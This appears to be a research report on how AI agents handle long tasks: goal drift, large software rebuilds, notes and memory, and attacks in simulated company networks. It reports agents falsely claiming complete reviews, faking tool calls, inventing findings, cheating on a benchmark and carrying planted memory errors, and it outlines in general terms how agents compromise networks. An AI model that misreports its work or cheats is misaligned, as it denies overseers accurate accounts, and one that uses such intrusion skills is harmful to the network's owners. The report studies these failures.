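They then let GPT-4o-mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had each of the newer models take over for another ten. Several of them continued the drift:

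- Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason followed GPT-4o-mini's example and moved further from the goal.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting the portfolio back to it.
- Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

In a related test, the fund started with a temporary goal and later had to switch to its main one. When newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had missed the switch, most of them put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, even though their instructions covered the whole budget.

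Agents also sometimes failed to adapt when their goal changed in the middle of a run. Menon and colleagues ran a model for 15 quarters with one goal, then replaced it with the opposite goal in the instructions and let the same model continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal when run without reasoning, but usually switched when run with it. An engineer who revises an assignment on the second day therefore can't assume that the agent will act on the new version, at least with models of that generation.

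The newer models stick to a goal well when their own history contains no lapses, but some of them drift if it does. This is a problem for operations in which one agent passes work to another, especially if a cheap model does the early stages. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A second simulation, in which the agent decides the order of patients in an emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Thirty quarters is also a short run compared with the thousands of messages in Vending-Bench 2, and neither this experiment nor the one on running totals includes a model from 2026.

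### Large programs

Agents have worked longest without help on software projects. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original and study its output, but has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent has never seen. The 25 target programs include file utilities, compression tools and software for biologists.

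Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251 without help. Epoch AI and METR believe this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and could manage only simpler programs such as a calendar, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

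The longest run Epoch AI mentions lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens. No model has solved the whole benchmark.

All the target programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this, and models rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

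A more important limit is that the agent can check any belief about what a command does by running it in the original program. The MirrorCode paper claims success only where there is "a detailed, checkable specification", a condition quoted in *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*. The same limit applies to a result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step.

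Teams of agents have written larger programs, with more help from people. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, which translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line program that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents wrote the code, while Carlini wrote many of the tests and changed the set-up when the agents got stuck. At one point all 16 were working on the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes, so Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, which left each agent with different files to work on. The agents took nearly all the actions, but without that change they might well have kept overwriting each other's fixes.

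In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents for about a week, and they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. In an earlier attempt, the agents had equal roles and picked their own tasks, and they avoided the difficult ones. The company had more success when some agents only planned and others only carried out the plans. Outside developers who downloaded the browser soon after the announcement found that it didn't compile. Cursor later fixed this.

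Agents also tend to conclude too early that they have finished. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Anthropic's engineers had Claude Opus 4.5 build a web application over many sessions. In later sessions, the agent would see that some features existed and declare the whole project complete, or mark a feature as done without testing it as a user would. In response, the engineers gave the agent a fixed list of over 200 features, all initially marked as failing, and a browser for testing them.

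### Research without an answer key

Nobody can write such a list for open-ended research, because part of the work is finding out what would count as a good result. METR has tested this with several generations of Claude.

One test used an unpublished machine learning problem that requires five key insights to solve. Claude Opus 4.6 found two and Claude Mythos Preview found four. Finding four would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Even so, METR saw weak judgement about which ideas were good, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. The model also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

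METR (2026) tested the models that followed on two tasks. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and the result is timed. In Sunlight, it does open-ended research and writes a report. In its November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

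That assessment dates from 23 September, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR has since studied AI research inside Anthropic with much better access. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Outsiders will find this hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A speed-up of 1.9 could also come either from agents that do long projects alone or from agents that do many short jobs for researchers.

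Anthropic had teams of experts work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology research problems for 16 hours, and most participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it. But in its report on the model, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

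### Which failures have shrunk

An execution failure occurs when the agent has a sound plan but gets a step wrong or loses its place in the plan, as with the late delivery. A planning failure occurs when the agent chooses the wrong step, as when it turned down $100 for a six-pack.

Agents have become much better at executing long tasks. When models kept running totals, reasoning removed most of the harm done by earlier errors. Drift under ordinary pressure fell to about zero, and an agent can now work on a program for 14 hours without losing track of the task. Agents are still weak when they continue from a history that someone else has spoiled, and on steps that nobody checks.

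Planning has improved unevenly. Rebuilding gotree requires a design for the whole program, so current models can break a large, well-defined goal into parts. They are worse at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether a result is good. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the same problem. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course from 1941. The model did work that might have taken people months, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't catch any of them itself.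 Mollick wasn't sure whether the model's taste or the instructions were to blame.

Mollick also told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments were planning. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. It estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40%, and asked for permission before sending records requests to local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students, but then asked for a demonstration instead of a launch, partly out of worry that customers would pay for a poor product. The model therefore never ran the business.

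## Experiments on notes, memory and the accuracy of agents' own records

The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler needed nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began with an empty context window, so the agents had to write down anything a later session would need. Records also help before the window is full, because accuracy can fall as the text grows. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses of between 14% and 85%.

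*KVMem* (2026) argues that summaries lose information because two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, copying during the database move might fail after an hour in one history and after ten minutes in another, and the agent might write "connection unreliable, use smaller batches" both times. An agent that has only this summary can't tell how small the batches must be.

### What agents write and when they read it

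| Record | What it contains | When an agent reads it | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier context | Goal, progress, next steps | At once, in place of the full history | Exact values, instructions, reasons for decisions |
| Progress file | What each session did | At the start of the next session | Whatever seemed unimportant at the time |
| Task list | Features or steps, each marked as done or not | When choosing what to do next | How well the finished items work |
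| Version history | Every saved change to the files | To check or undo earlier work | Attempts the agent never saved |
| Shared files | Plans, requests and test results | When another agent takes its turn | The work behind each message |

Engineers call the first of these compaction. Scaffolds usually trigger it when the text reaches 90 to 95% of the window, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Compaction shrinks the text by 90 to 99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two summaries of the same history may keep different details. Codex shows users a warning that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes.

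In a small test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, had it compress them about 37-fold, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and admitted that it no longer had the other 12. It is reassuring that Claude made nothing up, but it was asked about each fact directly, whereas an agent in the middle of a job may not realise that it is missing one.

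Files last longer than a summary. In Anthropic's set-up for building a web application over many sessions, the first session creates a feature list, a progress file, a version history and a script that starts the program. Each later session begins by reading the notes and running the script, and ends by saving the changes and updating the progress file. According to a conference page from AI Engineer (2026), the engineers kept the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

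A version history also lets an agent restore an earlier version of the code. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that coding agents' memory does not use this ability. If a developer undoes a change, the agent's note about it can remain and mislead the agent in the next session.

Agents that work together can share files too. In a set-up from March 2026, Anthropic had one agent plan an application, a second build it and a third test it. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one part of a game-making program, they settled on 27 criteria.

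### A job that changes hands halfway

Suppose an online shop calculates the wrong tax when a customer returns part of an order. A developer asks an agent to fix this without changing the payments table. The agent rewrites the calculation, and all 41 tests pass. It then adds a test for refunds in yen, which have no cents, and it fails because the result is off by one. The agent tries rounding each item separately, but this breaks two other tests, so it undoes the change. The session then ends.

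Here are two notes the agent might leave for a fresh instance:

| | Useful note | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Work so far | Rewrote the tax calculation for refunds. Not finished. | Fixed the tax calculation. |
| Tests | Ran all 42 after the last edit. 41 pass. Yen refunds are off by one. | All tests pass. |
| Failed attempts | Rounding each item separately broke two tests. Undone. | |
| Limits | Don't change the payments table. | |
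| Open question | Does the monthly tax report still use the old calculation? | |
| Next step | Find where the program rounds yen, then rerun all tests. | Update the documentation. |

The new instance can go straight to the rounding problem if it has the useful note. If it has the misleading one, it will probably update the documentation and report that the job is complete. Even if it finds the problem with yen, it may repeat the failed attempt or change the payments table, because it doesn't know about the developer's instruction.

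The agent didn't need to invent anything to write the misleading note. All the tests did pass at one point, just not after the last change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found similar cases in real sessions:

- An agent merged two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project.
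- Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version.
- A third added four tasks to a list of six and recorded a total of 14 in the project's status file. The user noticed, and the agent corrected it to 10.

### What a successor gains from notes

KC and Budathoki (2026) tested handovers like this one in *Handoff Debt*. They had the small open model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 programming tasks and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after the first edit or the first test result, which produced 181 unfinished states. From each state, a fresh agent continued with the same files and either no history, the full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields like those in the table above. They repeated this with three models as the successor.

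| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median actions and tool results | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| | Tasks solved | 46% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Gemma | Median actions and tool results | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | Tasks solved | 42% | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| Devstral | Median actions and tool results | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | Tasks solved | 34% | 49% | 44% | 45% |

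Both kinds of notes saved the successor a lot of work, but they clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral, the model that did worst without them. The other two models' gains were small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes when the first agent had left the task unsolved. So the notes mostly spared the successor from rediscovering things it could have found out for itself.

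The full log gave the best results but made the first prompt about nine times as long as notes did, on tasks that take a person at most four hours. In an operation lasting days, the log wouldn't fit in the context window. The successor agents were told to check the notes against the files, which probably limited the harm from bad notes.

### Agents with and without a complete log

An agent that can search a log doesn't have to read all of it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. All the agents could write notes and programs to files, and some also had a complete log kept by the scaffold.

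GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Fox and colleagues then deleted the agent's own files after every call to the model. The score fell to 19.9% without the log but hardly changed with it, at 40.7%. The agent's own notes therefore added about four points when there was no other record, and almost nothing when there was. The test may understate the notes' value, because recent moves could still be in the context window after the files were deleted.

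Being able to search the log mattered as much as having it. An agent that could only read files scored 23.1%, while one that could also search them and run Python on them scored 38.3%.

Memory can also build up over several attempts. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, Fox and colleagues let agents play five games in a row in the same dungeon. The score estimates a human player's chance of winning from the furthest point the agent reached. The log made little difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

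A complete record doesn't always help. Salle and colleagues also saved the full history to a file before each summary in tests where agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models. This never clearly beat an ordinary summary, and on the research papers it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The history is probably less useful in these tasks because a half-built program already contains most of what the next step requires, whereas in a game with unknown rules the history is the main source of information.

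### Summaries keep the task and lose the rules

For newer models, frequent summaries did little harm to the work itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether Salle and colleagues triggered a summary at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on research papers when summaries were triggered at 160,000 tokens. Letting a cheaper model write the summaries made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same papers by 16 points.

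The summaries preserved the rules less reliably. The instructions for the program-rebuilding task forbade copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything but original work. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. A rule missing from one summary can't be recovered in the next. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the scaffold's prompt included an explicit request to keep constraints.

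Some agents in these runs cheated, but they started before the first summary, so forgetting the rules can't have been the cause. Forgetting them would still make a later violation harder to prevent.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement from the half-finished program, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payments table" may exist only in the conversation. An agent that keeps working towards its goal can therefore look persistent even though it has lost the limits that came with the goal. Keeping the original assignment in the context word for word would protect rules given at the start, but not instructions that a user adds later.

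### When a record carries an error forward

A wrong entry can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to look further. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in a model's memory during long conversations and tracked their effect on the final answers. By the end, 80% of the altered entries were still in memory. They raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the model cited the altered entry as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers.

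Rewriting the memory doesn't necessarily remove such errors. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim survives when a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) used a simplified simulation in which an agent read a few stored records, answered a question and added its answer to the store. Even without an attacker, the store could end up 99% false, depending largely on the first few steps. Real agents have more chances to notice an error because they can test a program or reread a file.

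Whether a record contains events or conclusions also makes a difference. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had three open models practise household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in text-based simulations, then tested them on new tasks. These were the average success rates, the first of them calculated from the separate results:

| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Tasks solved |
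|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Logs of what it did and how it turned out | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from the logs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Logs, with fresh advice for each task that it then discarded | 59.9% |

Agents did better with any of the four kinds of memory than with none, but adding rules to the logs made the results worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that bad rules reproduce themselves. For example, if an agent concludes that it should always buy the first product in the search results, its next logs will show it doing so, and it may derive the same rule from those logs even if someone has deleted the original.

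The evidence for this loop is mostly correlational, but the direct comparison between keeping and discarding the advice is stronger. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded the advice and 27% when it kept it. The more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96% of the time without the advice and 93% with it, so keeping the advice may do less harm with better models. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested memory on longer tasks with a Claude Sonnet model and found that memory generally helped, though the gains were much larger in some fields than in others.

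### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their logs. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain what the review had covered. All the files fitted in the context window, so lack of space could not explain any unread files. The study counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

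In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In reports on those runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review 53% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27% of the time and admitted it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports (false claims or omissions), at 59% of its incomplete reviews, and the smallest version of GPT-5.6 had the highest, at 96%. Within a family of models, the more capable ones were no more honest about gaps.

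Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but their readers at least knew to look again.

The agents opened more files when they were made to use subagents, but depending on the model, 83 to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. This is a problem for large operations, in which the main agent may know a subagent's work only from its report. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

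These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence after simpler collections failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them, though some were as minor as a wrong count. In a separate sample of claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

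*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at user complaints in 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate reports by the agents featured in 23% of the 16,118 problems found. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Users can only complain about errors they notice, so the real number is higher.

Developers see the same tendency in long runs. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, so it added a separate tester. An agent working alone produced a video game maker that looked fine, but the games didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and a tester, the games worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

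The tester also needed work. Early versions found real problems but then justified approving the result anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6, the builder worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, and the tester still found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

### Notes as evidence

An agent that restarts successfully with notes might have succeeded without them. In the handover experiment, successors that received only the files still solved 34 to 46% of the tasks. Deleting the notes, as Fox and colleagues did, is a better test of whether they help.

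The scaffold often determines whether an agent keeps any notes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that five kept nothing from one task to the next. Others kept learned rules, and OpenCode stored every message and tool result. The same model could therefore seem forgetful in one scaffold and diligent in another. An entry that no template required, such as a note about an unexpected dependency between two programs, is better evidence about the model itself.

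An agent's notes can give investigators a convenient guide to its aims, findings and next steps, but they can also record successes that never happened. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude kept detailed records but also invented findings. Comparing the notes with an automatic log helps. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims.

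This only works if the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Investigators therefore need a log from software that the agent can't alter, such as the model provider's own record of requests and responses.

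## Simulated attacks on whole networks, with and without defences

Faked logs are less of a worry in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. The testers own every machine, so they can check for themselves which ones an agent took over. They can also start each model from the same position, repeat an attack ten times, and change one thing about the network to see what difference it makes.

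### From single puzzles to networks

The simpler kind of security test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player finds and exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But even a hard exercise tests only one skill, on a system the player knows has a weakness.

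In a range, the player has to move from machine to machine. A company's most valuable data usually sits in a part of the network that outsiders can't reach directly, so an attacker must first get into a less important machine and find something there, such as a password, that gives access to the next. The player also has to work out which machines are useful, because most lead no further. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave the limited complexity of exercises as one reason for building ranges, along with their lack of realism and their poor representation of the monitoring a real attacker would face.

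There are several ways to score a run:

- If the builders planned a route through the network, they can count how many of its steps the agent completed.
- They can count the machines the agent took control of.
- They can check only whether it reached the final objective.

Counting completed steps shows whether an agent failed immediately or near the end, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. However, the steps follow one planned route, so an agent that found a different way in could get less credit than it deserves.

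As in other benchmarks, nobody steers the agent during a run, so the open question is how difficult an operation it can carry out, and against what defences.

### AISI's three ranges

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must take it over completely. The planned route has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

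Cooling Tower has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route for the agent to find.

These are the results AISI has published since April 2026. The confidence intervals follow from the number of runs alone.

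| Range | Model | Runs that finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | none | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
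| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Over its first ten runs, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16.

The newer version was a later checkpoint (saved state) of the same model, so, as AISI pointed out, capabilities can jump without a new release. The difference between six successes and three could easily be luck with so few runs, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The model needn't have improved much at any one step, because small gains in reliability compound over 32 steps.

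The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

The number of steps a model completes in a range doesn't show why it failed. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall like this may mean the model lacked the security skill for a particular step, or that it couldn't sustain planning and execution for long enough.

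In the same results, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on single exercises, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. This hints at weak sustained planning, although AISI treats the comparison between ranges as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. A better test would give the model the step where it stalled as a separate exercise, with everything it needed from the earlier steps. If it succeeded, lack of skill couldn't explain the stall.

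These results don't show how the models would perform against a defended network, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders (people or systems that watch a network and respond to attacks as they happen), no defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

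The lack of a penalty affects how to interpret a 30% success rate. If runs are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts at that rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone, and the second would then face different conditions.

### How much the budget decides

Models were still completing steps of The Last Ones as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. A model whose run stopped at step 22 might therefore have gone further with more tokens.

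The limit reflects the need to keep tests comparable and affordable more than what an attacker could pay. At the developers' advertised prices, a run that used the whole budget cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the best models at security work.

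A larger token budget helps only if the agent does something useful with it. An agent that keeps repeating itself can use 100 million tokens without completing another step. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, which is some evidence of persistence. It isn't conclusive, because the average can keep rising when a few runs make progress late, even if the others stalled much earlier.

### Zero Energy

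AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Agents start with a connection to the network but no login, and have to gain administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they were given only this objective.

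GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

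GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI uses for its cyber time horizons. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost around $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, with no human intervention. This shows that an agent can sustain an attack for almost two days, though the longer run isn't more impressive, since both models reached the same objective.

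The result is also better evidence of planning than The Last Ones. When a range's designer plants a route, they have already decided which weakness leads to which machine, and an agent can get a long way by recognising familiar kinds of weakness. In Zero Energy the agents had to work out the route themselves. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen agents do this in any of its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as the compromise of a more secure network without human help.

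Several limits apply, and they affect different conclusions:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That has no bearing on what the models can do, but it means that the success rates don't apply to the versions the public can use.
- Automated protection software ran on the machines, but there was no security team, and neither a person nor an AI responded to the attack.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
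- A fault in the router let the agents reach protected internal services as if they were already inside. They didn't have to take over the outer machines first, as AISI had intended.

The last of these shortened the operation by a stage. The result still has value, because real networks have faults too, and exploiting ones that the builders overlooked is a large part of what attackers do. But these runs don't show whether the agents would have got through the outer machines. Repeating the test with the router fixed would answer that, and help check whether the shortcut partly explains why every run succeeded.

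The simulated company was also unusually simple. It was small, kept everything on its own premises, and had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. A real network could be easier or harder to attack, because old systems give an attacker more openings but a larger network gives it more places to waste time. AISI also noted that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results.

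(AISI has also had to look at its own precautions. After an incident in July 2026 it said it would restrict internet access in its tests more tightly and monitor them in real time, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).)

### Where the chains break

When an agent succeeds in every run, the runs don't show what would stop it. Agents fail far more often on two open collections of ranges from Chinese researchers.

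Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *RangeFactory*, a system that creates ranges automatically. They had agents join single machines with known, published weaknesses into networks in which one compromise makes the next possible. They kept a range only if an agent with instructions for each weakness could complete the whole attack. This gave them 1,148 ranges based on 287 different chains, each with three targets, one behind the other.

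They then had four models attack the ranges without those instructions, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, though, the models received a description of the network and its known weaknesses. The last column below gives the average chance of getting through each of the two later stages, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Reached first target | Reached all three | Finished, of runs that reached the first | Average per later stage |
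|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got a foothold failed later, which they call a gap between getting in and sustaining an attack. The gap is real, but it doesn't mean that the agents got worse as the attack went on, because a constant chance of failure at each stage would produce the same gap. Every model was more likely to get through an average later stage than to reach the first target. Kimi K3, which also has results for the middle target, succeeded about 87% of the time at each of the two later stages.

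The runs that reached the first target were probably on ranges that suited the model, which would inflate the later figures. Three stages in an hour may also be too few to reveal the problems of long runs, such as lost context or goal drift.

What the agents knew at the start made a much larger difference than the depth of the network. Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,541 runs in all, including 4,393 in which Kimi K3 attacked without instructions:

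| What Kimi K3 received | No target reached | One or two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 53.7% | 31.2% | 15.1% |
| The same, plus a map of the network | 47.5% | 32.6% | 19.9% |
| The same, plus the services, known weaknesses and required logins | 26.3% | 18.0% | 55.7% |

About three quarters of the runs that got a foothold went on to finish when the agent had full information, compared with about a third when it had only the address and the objective. The networks and weaknesses were the same, so most of the additional failures must have come from the agent not finding out what to attack next, or not recognising it. A map alone helped very little. Full information may have helped partly because some of these published weaknesses were in the model's training data, so it needed only their names to know how to exploit them.

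Kimi K3's success rate fell only from 60.8% to 50.2% when the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50 and the attack chain stayed the same. The median run went from 104 tool calls to 177, and from 33 minutes to 57. Runs were limited to an hour, so some of those that failed on the larger networks may have run out of time.

The second collection, AgentCyberRange, gives a closer view of what agents overlook. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built eight company-like networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines are part of an attack route and the other 113 are decoys. The agents got an entry address, 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5 did best and solved 31.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 15%. (Opus also refused to continue in 12 runs, which don't count towards its score.)

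Liu and colleagues found two main weaknesses in the failed runs:

1. The agents spent much of their effort on machines that had nothing to exploit. An experienced tester would have ranked the machines by what they were likely to lead to.
2. They didn't make enough use of what they had already won. In one network, the agents took over an internal wiki but never searched it systematically for the login that led to the next system. None of the six models completed this task, and neither did an agent designed specifically for security testing.

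In the second failure, the agents seem not to have used what they found at one stage to choose the next. They had the technical skill to take over the wiki, and the information was there to read, but they seem to have treated the wiki as the end goal.

GPT-5.5 tended to fail on the same tasks when it tried them again, as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks. It solved 43.9% of tasks in at least one of three runs. If every task had an independent 31.7% chance of being solved in each run, three runs would have solved 68%.

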